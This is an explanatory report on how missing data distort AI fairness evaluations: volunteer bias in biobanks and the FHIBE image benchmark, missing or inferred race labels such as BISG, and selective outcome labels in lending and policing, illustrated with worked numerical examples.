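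In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, a second team (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) weighted the volunteers to match a health survey on 14 characteristics. The weighting changed estimates of how far genes account for a trait by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but it changed estimates of how far two traits share genetic influences by as much as 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team had left out 28,371 participants who did not describe themselves as white, so its results cannot show whether volunteering distorts comparisons between ethnic groups.

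Van Alten and colleagues studied associations between pairs of yes-or-no characteristics and found that weighting removed 87% of the bias on average. When they built the weights without the two characteristics they were comparing, it removed 69%. The lower figure is the better guide for AI evaluators, because no census records how often a system fails on each person, so they can't include failure rates in the weights. After weighting, the half-million volunteers provided only as much information as a representative sample about a third of that size.

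Men and women may also volunteer for different reasons. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* reports that gene variants outside the sex chromosomes are associated with a person's sex in databases that people actively join, including those of UK Biobank and the testing company 23andMe, but not in databases with more passive enrolment. No known biological mechanism would make these variants more common in one sex, so the likely explanation is that some inherited traits affect men's and women's willingness to join differently. A test set with equal numbers of male and female volunteers would still have this problem.

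Some comparisons among volunteers can still be valid. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) points out that a genetic association can remain valid if selection is unrelated to it after researchers account for what they have measured. The equivalent condition for a fairness test is that the cases of people who refused are missing at random.

### Medical AI tested on volunteers

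Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, trained a program to recognise high blood pressure from UK Biobank photographs of the retina and tested it on a tenth of the 80,966 images. They scored it by how often it ranked a person with the condition above a person without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.71 overall but 0.55 for people over 70, who supplied 2.5% of the images. Scores also differed by 0.10 between the best and worst assessment centres, although all used the same type of scanner. Differences in age, image quality and the share of people with high blood pressure did not explain the gap between centres.

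Both the training and the test images came from volunteers, so the study cannot show how well the program would work on people who ignored the invitation. In the whole population, the gap between age groups could be wider if illness makes retinas harder to read, or narrower if severe high blood pressure leaves clearer signs.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) offers a way to limit this uncertainty. It divides the causes of selection into those with a known distribution in the target population, such as income, and those recorded in detail only for participants, such as disability. The method weights participants to match the population on income and assumes the worst case for disability. If, after weighting, the system errs on 5% of participants without a disability and 20% of those with one, then in the simplest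 case the true error rate can be no higher than 20%, however many disabled people did not take part.

In tests on simulated data, a large US research database and hospital records, the limit was close to the true error. It holds only if the participants' records include everything that influenced who took part, and if every kind of person had some chance of taking part. For example, if people stayed away because they distrusted researchers, and nobody recorded distrust, the true error could be above the limit. An evaluator comparing two groups would need a limit for each, and could not tell which group the system serves worse if the two possible ranges of error overlapped.

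Hospitals that recruit their own patients as volunteers can study refusal more directly. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* compares members of a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, with other patients of the same health system, whose records are in the same format.

### Volunteer speech recordings

Speech researchers often use Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud on its website. Volunteers can give their age, gender and accent, but many don't. People who stammer or read with difficulty are probably less likely to record anything, and people who worry about being identified are probably less likely to give these details. A comparison of a speech recognition system's error rates for women and men therefore covers only volunteers who were willing to both record themselves and state their gender.

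### A paid benchmark: FHIBE

Sony AI paid participants and set targets for each group when it created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which tests software that finds, outlines or recognises people in photographs. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues introduced FHIBE in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

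Sony recruited participants through companies that manage crowdworkers. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) says that participants had to be adults and could not live in mainland China, a country under US sanctions, or California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. More than a quarter of Americans live in those four states. Sony probably avoided them because Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws on biometric data such as face scans, and California has a broad privacy law. Privacy laws can therefore keep the people they protect out of the tests that check whether face software works for them.

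Sony also excluded adults whose disability or illness might leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse or neglect. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the project, said that photographs of children would have made the benchmark more useful and diverse, but that collecting them raised too many privacy and rights problems. Researchers therefore cannot use FHIBE to test whether a car's camera detects children as reliably as adults.

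All the instructions were in English, and participants had to answer two of three multiple-choice language questions correctly. In many countries, English ability is correlated with schooling and income, and so with the cameras people own and where they take pictures. It may therefore be related to whether software can find a person's face, even though it has no direct effect. The invitation also warned that strangers might use the published photographs for deepfakes or fake dating profiles, which probably discouraged the people whom such misuse could harm most.

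Participants earned a median of 12 times the local minimum wage. The suppliers paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people. Some people apparently sent in photographs of others, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that the higher pay encouraged them.

Sony collected 28,703 images. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the instructions, and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It later removed another 3,848 images, of 1,718 people, because it suspected that the sender was not the person shown. These images were more likely than the rest to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Sony had offered extra pay for images of scarce groups, which attracted images it then had to remove, so those groups remained scarce.

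Some suspect images may remain. A specialist searched by hand for 400 of the 2,017 people left and found photographs of 14 online, and Sony removed them. At the same rate, about 57 of the other 1,617 would also have photographs online, though some may be genuine participants who had posted their own pictures.

Sony had asked for a roughly even spread over 50 intersectional groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. That would have put about 20% of the people shown in each of five age bands and 20% in each of five regions of ancestry. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* gives the counts behind these shares:

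| Age | Share of people shown | Ancestry | Share of people shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | Africa | 48% |
| 30–39 | 23% | Asia | 40% |
| 40–49 | 9% | Europe | 8% |
| 50–59 | 8% | Americas | 7% |
| 60 and over | 4% | Oceania | 1% |

In these shares, each person counts once for every image they appear in, and the ancestry shares add up to more than 100% because some people gave several regions. Only pronouns were split nearly evenly, with 53% "he" and 46% "she". When evaluators divide people by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone together, the typical group has nine images, which may show only one or two people because participants supplied about six each.

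FHIBE still includes people who are mostly missing from web collections. About 45% of its images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% in COCO, a popular collection of web photographs. Nearly 72% come from lower-middle-income countries, but only 0.3% come from the poorest countries.

### What FHIBE found about models

Xiang and colleagues tested existing programs on eight tasks, such as detecting faces and deciding whether two photographs show the same person. People over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the worst results. People under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the best results. The pattern varied between programs. For example, one face detector did best on a group of women of African ancestry.

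Detailed descriptions of each image helped explain some gaps. One program detected men's faces less well than women's, partly because more of the men were bald. Another was worse at outlining the features of older faces, largely because it did poorly on grey and white beards. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default.

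Other gaps depended on the test set. The next table shows how often three programs recognised that two photographs showed the same person, with the threshold set so that each program wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of different people. IMDB-WIKI consists of web photographs of actors.

| Program | FHIBE, "he" | FHIBE, "she" | IMDB-WIKI, men | IMDB-WIKI, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 82% | 60% | 51% | 47% |
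| ArcFace | 98% | 87% | 66% | 66% |
| CurricularFace | 99% | 97% | 70% | 71% |

With ArcFace, the gap was 11 points among FHIBE's paid participants and zero among the actors. Xiang and colleagues traced FHIBE's gap to women's hairstyles, which varied more between photographs. Sony had asked for pictures from different days and in different clothes, which may have increased that variation. To decide which result applies, an evaluator needs to know how much people's appearance will change between photographs in actual use.

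The direction of a gap can also change. Faster R-CNN, a program that detects people, scored 0.92 out of 1 on the darkest-skinned people in FHIBE and 0.88 on the lightest-skinned. On FACET, an earlier fairness benchmark, it scored 0.79 on the darkest and 0.81 on the lightest. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference between skin tones among FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, so the gap on FHIBE probably came from how people posed and framed their photographs. Similarly, programs that outline people did better on images from Angola, where the typical image showed 30 of 33 marked points on the body, than on images from Morocco, where it showed 25.

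Photographs that people agree to share also tend to be easier for software to analyze. FHIBE's participants chose their own pictures, and Sony rejected those with unnecessary blur, so most show one person near the middle of the frame and close to the camera. DETR, another program that detects people, scored at least 0.95 for both women and men on FHIBE but 0.81 for both on FACET. The high FHIBE scores do not predict how well DETR would work on a crowded street, and a gap between groups that appears only in difficult images would not show up in FHIBE results.

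### What consent gained and what it cost

By accepting these limits, Sony got photographs it could lawfully publish, including some from the European Union. The people pictured also reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, whereas most image collections rely on annotators' guesses. Xiang and colleagues found that only four of 27 other collections used in fairness tests mentioned consent. Creators had withdrawn seven of the 27, usually without giving a reason.

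Consent was also expensive. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $30 for each one published, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform added $450,000. Consent limits what evaluators can test, too. FHIBE's terms forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement and certain high-risk systems in education, work and immigration, all uses in which a gap in error rates can do serious harm.

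Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony then deletes their images and, where possible, substitutes others that match on pronouns, age group and ancestry. It also tries to match features that affect how difficult an image is, but it cannot guarantee that a system will make the same mistakes on the new images. Suppose a system fails on 4 of the 20 people in a small group, and two of those four withdraw. If it works on their replacements, the group's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, although the system hasn't changed.

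Withdrawals may be rare. Schoeler and colleagues removed only 161 of about half a million UK Biobank participants because they had withdrawn. But one or two withdrawals can matter in FHIBE, whose face-recognition test includes just 11 people of Oceanian ancestry. Users must delete the old version whenever Sony releases a new one, so if a later model scores better, they cannot rerun it on the original images to find out whether the model improved or the test became easier.

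## Missing group labels: people who cannot be assigned to a group

Someone can agree to take part in a test without the evaluators learning their race, age or sex. That person's result then counts towards the system's overall error rate, but not towards any group's.

Many organisations never asked people which groups they belong to. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), US health insurers do not know the race of most of their members, because the information is expensive to collect and many people withhold it for fear of discrimination. US law requires lenders to record the race of mortgage applicants but generally forbids them to ask about it for credit cards, car loans and student loans. In the European Union, data protection law restricts what companies may record about ethnicity, health or religion.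 Holding such data is also risky, because anyone who steals it learns who belongs to which minority.

### What dropping unlabelled people does to a gap

The usual shortcut is to drop everyone without a group label, a form of complete-case analysis. This distorts the comparison between groups if the system makes more errors on those people and they make up more of one group than another.

| Answer | People | Errors | Error rate |
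|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Group B | 600 | 36 | 6% |
| Declined | 500 | 100 | 20% |

Evaluators who drop the 500 people without a group label will report a gap of 1 point. But if 100 of them belong to A and 400 to B, and the system is wrong for 20% of each, the true error rates are 6.5% for A and 11.6% for B, a gap of 5.1 points.

The evaluators could tell that something was wrong because the system's overall error rate, 9.1%, did not lie between the rates for A and B, as it would have if everyone had a label. But they could not tell how to correct the gap between the groups. If all 100 errors among the people who declined were on members of B, and the other 400 people belonged to A, B's error rate would be 16 points higher than A's. If the errors were all on members of A and the other 400 people belonged to B, A's rate would be 11 points higher. Evaluators who drop unlabelled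 people should at least publish how many there were and how often the system failed on them.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

American regulators and researchers often infer missing labels. Their standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial disparities in care. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a case that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Colorado's draft rules for insurers also allow inferred race.

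BISG starts with a Census Bureau list that gives the racial make-up of the people who share each surname. According to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, the 2010 list covers about 160,000 surnames, each of which at least 100 people had. The method then looks up what share of each racial group's national population lives in the person's neighbourhood. It combines the two by Bayes' rule, here for a person with surname *s* living in place *g*:

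$$P(\text{race} \mid s, g) = \frac{P(\text{race} \mid s) \times P(g \mid \text{race})}{\text{sum of the same product over all races}}$$

For example, suppose 40% of people with a given surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 0.5 in every 10,000 white Americans. The products are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for white, so the address raises the probability that a person with that surname is Black from 40% to 0.8 out of 1.1, or 73%.

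Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that relatives who share a surname often live near each other. About 10% of people also have a surname that is not on the surname list, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), and BISG uses the national racial make-up for them instead. Few countries outside the United States publish the tables that the method needs, so *ℓBISG* (2026) describes it as mostly confined to that country.

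BISG is fairly accurate for the largest groups. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* reports concordance scores of 0.93 to 0.95 for white, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people. A score of 0.95 means that, given one person from a group and one from outside it, BISG assigns the group member a higher probability of belonging to the group 95% of the time. BISG is less reliable for American Indians, Alaska Natives and people of more than one race. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates*, which used BISG on claims in Washington State, left these people out of its results for that reason. An audit that relies on BISG may have to leave them out too.

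### Why inferred labels can widen or narrow a gap

BISG produces probabilities, and its designers did not intend it to label individuals. Many analysts still use it to do so by setting a threshold, such as 80%, assigning everyone above it to the group and dropping the rest. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out in *Fairness Under Unawareness* when this overstates or understates a gap between groups.

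The paper's simplest example has two neighbourhoods of 100 people, and the analyst knows where each person lives but not which group they belong to. The rich neighbourhood has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poor one has 30 of A and 70 of B. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 points. The analyst uses a threshold of 50%, assigning everyone to the group that makes up more than half of their neighbourhood. This labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, so the analyst finds a gap of 100 points.

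The same method understates the gap if the bank decides by group rather than neighbourhood. Suppose it approves 80% of A and 40% of B in both neighbourhoods. It then approves 68 people in the rich neighbourhood and 52 in the poor one, so the analyst finds a gap of 16 points instead of 40.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues propose splitting each person between the groups according to the probabilities. Someone from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. A third approach, regression, finds the two group approval rates that best reproduce the neighbourhoods' approval rates. The next table shows the results of all three approaches for the two banks.

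| How the bank decides | True gap | Threshold | Split labels | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood only | 40 points | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| By group only | 40 points | 16 | 6.4 | 40 |

Split labels give the correct gap if both groups have the same approval rate within each neighbourhood, and regression does if each group's approval rate is the same in every neighbourhood. A real bank's approval rates probably vary with both group and neighbourhood, and the data do not show how much each matters. The 250-point gap comes from estimated approval rates of 175% for A and −75% for B, which are impossible and would alert the analyst. A milder violation of regression's assumption would produce a wrong but believable number. The same arithmetic applies to gaps in error rates.

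Chen, Kallus and colleagues used about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race, and inferred race from the address alone. Split labels understated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the threshold method overstated them. The overstatement generally grew as the threshold rose, and so did the share of applicants dropped, which was 6.5% at a 50% threshold and 63% at a 90% threshold.

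Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, who work for the New York company Stratyfy, favour regression and related methods in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025). To make their assumption more plausible, they infer race from the surname but not the address, because a neighbourhood can itself affect approval. They also adjust for the racial make-up of different income levels. In a partly simulated test based on Los Angeles mortgages from 2023, their method had a typical error of 2.2 percentage points in the ratio of Black to white approval rates, compared with 10.6 for split labels. The method still fails if lenders treat people of the same race differently according to their surnames.

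### A range instead of a single number

Kallus and colleagues argue that analysts should stop looking for a single number for the gap between racial groups when one dataset has addresses and decisions but no race, and another has addresses and race but no decisions. Many different gaps are consistent with both datasets, and more data of the same kind will not identify the true one.

They calculate the range of possible gaps instead. If a share *a* of a neighbourhood belongs to group A and the bank approves a share *y* of its people, then:

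$$\max(0,\ a + y - 1)\ \le\ \text{share in A and approved}\ \le\ \min(a,\ y)$$

The bank that decides only by group approves 68 people in the rich neighbourhood. At most 30 of them can belong to B, so between 38 and 68 belong to A. In the poor neighbourhood, between 0 and 30 of the 52 approved people belong to A. In total, the bank approves between 38 and 98 of the 100 members of A, and the rest of its 120 approvals go to B. The gap can therefore be anything from 44 points in favour of B to 76 points in favour of A.

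Better information about group membership narrows the range of possible gaps. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group, the gap would be between 26 and 46 points, which is enough to show that the bank approves A more often. The range also narrows when the address predicts the decision. For the bank that decides only by neighbourhood, the gap is exactly 40 points.

Kallus and colleagues applied this to 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to infer race. The ranges all contained the true gap, but they were all too wide to rule out a gap of zero. They also tested an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using the records of 4,891 patients. There they could use genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose, and the ranges were much narrower. Most companies have nothing as informative as a genetic test, so their ranges will often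 be too wide to show which group the system serves worse.

### Building a test set from two incomplete ones

Evaluators can get a single fairness estimate from two datasets by adding an assumption. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, imagine a bank that knows its customers' occupation, savings and loan outcome, and a census that records occupation and race. Their simplest method draws an occupation, then draws savings and a loan outcome from the bank's customers in that occupation and, separately, a race from the census for the same occupation. This assumes that, among people in the same occupation, race is unrelated to savings and loan outcome. Repeating these draws many times produces a synthetic test set in which everyone has a race label.

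They tested the idea on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. They set aside 30% of the records as a real test set and split the columns of the rest into two tables with one column in common. They then built 18 synthetic test sets using three methods. The best results were very close to those on the real data. For race in COMPAS, two fairness measures matched to three decimal places. For race in Adult, a measure that averages the gaps in true and false positive rates was off by as little as 0.003. Results by age in the German data were less accurate.

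In practice the method would probably do worse. The two tables in each test came from the same set of people, whereas a bank's customers differ from the people in a census. The shared columns were also unusually helpful. One in Adult records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which reveals the person's sex, and one in COMPAS is a risk score, which no census collects.

Drawing race and savings separately also assumes that people in the same occupation have similar savings whatever their race. If Black teachers have less saved than white teachers and the bank's model rejects them more often, the synthetic data will show neither difference. Measuring a gap in approval rates this way is equivalent to splitting each customer's label by occupation, which gave a gap of 6.4 points instead of 40 for the bank that decided by group.

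In a follow-up with the same main title, Ramineni and colleagues drop the assumption and calculate ranges, as Kallus and colleagues do. They simulated 25,000 cases with three yes-or-no variables each, and every range contained the true value. The average of the possible gaps was almost exactly right when averaged over all cases, but it typically missed by about 15 percentage points in a single case. An auditor has only one case, so the range is more useful than the average.

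### Self-reported labels and labels assigned by others

Labels that others assign or infer, such as a receptionist's guess at a patient's ethnicity, can be badly wrong. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. It also reports that poor ethnicity records in Scotland's health service hid a 68% higher COVID-19 risk among White Gypsy/Travellers.

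Random mistakes in group labels make a gap look smaller. If a system errs on 5% of group A and 10% of group B, and a fifth of the people labelled B belong to A, the measured error rate for B is 9%. But observers' mistakes often depend on appearance, which may also affect the system, and such mistakes can make the gap look larger. If a face-recognition program errs on 5% of A, 15% of the darker-skinned half of B and 5% of the lighter-skinned half, and observers label only the darker-skinned half as B, the measured rate for B is 15%. The measured gap is then 10 points, when the true gap is 5.

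Inferred labels can make a measured disparity too small or too large. Xin and colleagues matched North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car-insurance prices in their postal areas. Assigning people to inferred racial categories mixed several real groups in each category, which pulled the estimates towards the price for the majority. The mistakes also varied with the racial make-up and wealth of the area, so the disparity could be wrong in either direction.

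Self-reported labels are the right choice for claims about people who identify with a group. Observers' labels can suit other questions, such as whether a program that evaluates video job interviews treats people worse when they look Black. Because the two kinds of label can disagree, an evaluator who has only observers' labels should collect self-reports from a sample of the same people and check whether the measured gap between groups changes.

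### Two audits with missing labels

The software company Anterior audited its own system for prior authorization, the process in which a US health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before a patient receives it. The system recommends either approval or further review by a person. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The audit recorded a patient's sex, age or race only if the medical documents stated it.

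Age was missing in 1.8% of cases, sex in 9.2% and race in 86.9%. Race was recorded for only 757 white patients and 164 others, whom Anterior combined into one non-white group. The system erred on 7.3% of the white patients and 6.7% of the non-white ones. Anterior had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 5 points. Before adjustment, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.8 points in favour of the non-white patients to 3.7 points against them, just inside that limit. When Selvaraj and colleagues adjusted for the insurers' guidelines and other characteristics, the intervals extended beyond the limit. They called the result for race inconclusive and found no meaningful difference for sex or age.

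The published figures imply that the system erred on about 7.2% of the patients whom Anterior could classify as white or non-white and 5.9% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that documents mention race at random. The error rate also combines wrong approvals with unnecessary reviews, and only unnecessary reviews delay treatment. If non-white patients had more unnecessary reviews and fewer wrong approvals, their overall error rate could still match that of white patients.

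Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether missing labels change what an audit recommends. Tomar simulated audits that compared an ordinary model with four methods for making it fairer, on four of the Folktables prediction tasks, and used a fixed rule to recommend one of the five options. Tomar then hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels and repeated the audits. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons.

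The recommendation changed even more often, 53.8% of the time, when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. With no labels at all, it changed 60.2% of the time, but two of the methods do nothing without labels and became copies of the ordinary model. When Tomar counted the copies as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

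The comparison somewhat understates the harm of missing labels, because changing the seed also changed which people were in the data, while hiding labels did not. Tomar hid labels only from the methods that build and adjust the models. The audits still used everyone's true race and sex to calculate error rates, so the study does not measure how much missing labels distort the gaps between groups. It shows that an auditor should rerun an audit with several seeds before attributing a changed recommendation to missing labels.

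### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. The audit must compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. It does this with impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Tomar notes that the audit must also state the number of people whose group is unknown, and that the city's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

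A fairness measure that leaves out people with no group label can be wrong even if the report states how many there were. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and knows the race of 600. Its tool selects 50% of the 300 in group A and 45% of the 300 in group B, so the published impact ratio (group B's selection rate divided by group A's) is 0.90. If the 400 unlabelled applicants are also split evenly, and the tool selects 50% of those in A but 30% of those in B, the ratio for all 1,000 is 0.78. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

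The 2% rule has a sound statistical reason, since a selection rate based on a handful of people is unreliable. But the limit is a share of the data, not a number of people, so in an audit of 50,000 applicants the auditor could leave out a group of 900, which is large enough to measure well. A group that makes up a small share of applicants everywhere, such as Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, could be missing from every employer's audit.

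For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the missing reports don't prove that the others broke it. Ramineni and colleagues cite another study of the law as evidence that auditors have trouble getting the data they need.

### The EU rule on sensitive data

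EU data protection law gives special protection to some kinds of data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. The AI Act requires representative datasets. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10(5) also lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

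The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, control and document who has access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

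These conditions protect people but make testing harder. If a provider cannot share the labels, an outside auditor cannot easily check its figures. After the provider deletes the labels, it cannot test a later version of the system on the same people. Under the condition about synthetic data, a provider may collect real labels only if methods like Ramineni and colleagues' are not good enough, so the accuracy of those methods becomes a legal question.

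### Whether to collect more labels

The main objection to collecting more group labels is that companies and governments can misuse them. A lender that records race can discriminate by race, and a government can demand a list of everyone who belongs to a persecuted minority. People in very small groups may be easy to identify even if the data omits their names. Inferring labels avoids asking people for them, but it assigns people an ethnicity without their consent, and the assignment is often wrong.

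Supporters of collection can reply that lenders can already estimate race from a surname and an address, as BISG does. Keeping race off the form therefore does little to stop a lender who wants to discriminate, but makes discrimination harder to detect. In US mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to record race, researchers can measure the gaps directly. Chen, Kallus and colleagues also used those records to find out how wrong inferred labels can be. This reply is weaker against the fear of a hostile government, because self-reported ethnicities are more accurate than guesses.

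However, a fairness test needs group labels for only a sample of people. To measure an error rate of about 6% to within 2 percentage points, evaluators need roughly 540 people from each group. They could ask a sample of people which group they belong to after the system has made its decision, and give the answers to an organisation that plays no part in those decisions. Some people would still decline, but evaluators would know how often the system had failed on them. If that rate were much higher than for those who answered, evaluators should not trust the measured gap between groups.

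## Missing outcomes: test sets limited to people who were approved, released or tested

To calculate a true positive rate for each group, evaluators need to know people's outcomes as well as their groups. With selective labels, they know the outcomes only of people who were previously approved, released or tested. If those earlier decisions were made differently for two groups, the measured rate can be wrong by a different amount for each group.

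Suppose a lender wants to replace its loan officers with a model. Groups A and B each contain 500 applicants who would repay a loan. The officers approved 450 of these applicants in group A but only 200 in group B.

| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 500 |
| Officers approved | 450 | 200 |
| Officers approved and model accepts | 420 | 190 |
| Model accepts, whatever the officers did | 440 | 300 |
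| Measured true positive rate | 93% | 95% |
| Real true positive rate | 88% | 60% |

The model turns away 40% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 12% in group A. But the lender only knows whether people repaid if the officers approved them, so it concludes from the measured rates that the model works slightly better for B. A lender that wanted to make the measured rates equal might even make it harder for people in B to get a loan.

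The gap comes almost entirely from the officers' decisions. Among the good borrowers they rejected, the model accepts 40% in group A (20 of 50) and 37% in group B (110 of 300). It does badly on these applicants in both groups, but they make up 60% of B's good borrowers and only 10% of A's.

More records of approved loans would not reveal the problem. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) uses causal diagrams to work out what evaluators can learn from such records. If a computer made the past decisions from recorded characteristics alone, the approved cases correctly show how likely people with given characteristics are to repay. They cannot show this if loan officers also considered something unrecorded that directly affects repayment. In either case, the approved cases do not show the mix of people who applied, so evaluators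 also need records of the rejected applicants or outside data about them.

Goel and colleagues also trained existing fairness methods on data with missing cases. On the Adult dataset, a method that equalises false positive rates left a gap of under 1 point in the incomplete training data but 7.3 points in the test data. On COMPAS, a version that equalises false negative rates left a gap of 0.6 points in the training data and 9.9 points in the test data. Ordinary overfitting may explain some of the increase.

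### Why equal measured rates can leave the same group worse off

Developers often adjust a model by giving each group its own score threshold, chosen so that the true positive rates match. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied what happens when they match the rates on people whom a prejudiced decision-maker selected. The gap that remains in the target population is:

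$$\text{remaining gap} = \text{fall in B's rate} - \text{fall in A's rate}$$

Each fall is the measured true positive rate minus the real one. In the lender's case, it is 35 percentage points for group B and 5 for group A.

B's rate falls further because the officers approved people in A with middling credit scores but demanded excellent scores from people in B. Nearly all the good borrowers in B's data therefore clear a high threshold, and a developer who looks only at them will set the threshold high. The model then rejects many other people in B who would also repay but have lower scores. The adjustment leaves B, the group that the officers treated worse, at a disadvantage.

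Kallus and Zhou mostly interpret the scores under the assumption that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people in the same group with the same recorded characteristics, approval is unrelated to repayment. This holds if the loan officers saw only what is in the records. It can fail if some applicants turn down a loan for a better offer from a competitor, since those applicants may be the most reliable borrowers.

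The result also holds only if selection lowers B's real rate by more than A's at the thresholds in question. In a simulation of loan applications, this was true of every adjustment that set the measured true positive rates between 58% and 95%. But it is not true of every selection rule. If the officers had approved 40% of B's applicants and 90% of A's at random, the measured rates would be correct despite the discrimination. In data on credit-card customers, hiding the 10% with the lowest incomes led to adjusted models that disadvantaged younger people over a range of thresholds, while hiding the 10% with the lowest income per dependant led to models that disadvantaged older people.

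Kallus and Zhou's main case is New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, in which police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011. About 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict who is unarmed, using records of people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon. They then imagined police using the model to choose whom to stop across the city. They made one version that equalised the share of innocent people wrongly targeted across groups, and another that also equalised the share of armed people missed. They weighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct.

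| | Innocent people targeted, after equalising this rate only | Innocent people targeted, after equalising both rates | Armed people missed, after equalising both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police records, every group | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| City, white | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| City, Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| City, Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| City, white Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| City, other | 16% | 17% | 18% |

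Rates that were equal in the police records were therefore unequal in the weighted data, and white people did best on both measures. But nobody knows what the police would have found on people they never stopped. Kallus and Zhou assume that, within each race and precinct, those people resemble the people the police did stop, even in the reasons for suspicion that officers wrote down. That is hard to believe for reasons such as "furtive movement", so the 20% figure for white Hispanic people is a poor forecast of how the model would perform in practice.

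### When officers act on things they do not record

Rambachan and Roth (2019) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Bias In, Bias Out?* and illustrate it with the same New York data. They assume that officers also act on unrecorded information, such as how a pedestrian behaves.

Suppose 10% of both Black and white pedestrians carry something illegal. Half of each group look nervous, and 16% of the nervous people carry something, compared with 4% of the calm ones. Unbiased officers would search only nervous people, so a model trained on their searches would estimate a 16% risk for both groups. If biased officers searched every Black pedestrian but only nervous white ones, the model would estimate a 10% risk for Black pedestrians and 16% for white ones. The model favours the group the officers discriminate against, and this effect grows as they discriminate more. Rambachan and Roth call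 this bias reversal.

The model's estimate of 16% for white pedestrians is correct for those in the data but too high for white pedestrians in general. A test on people the police searched would not detect this error.

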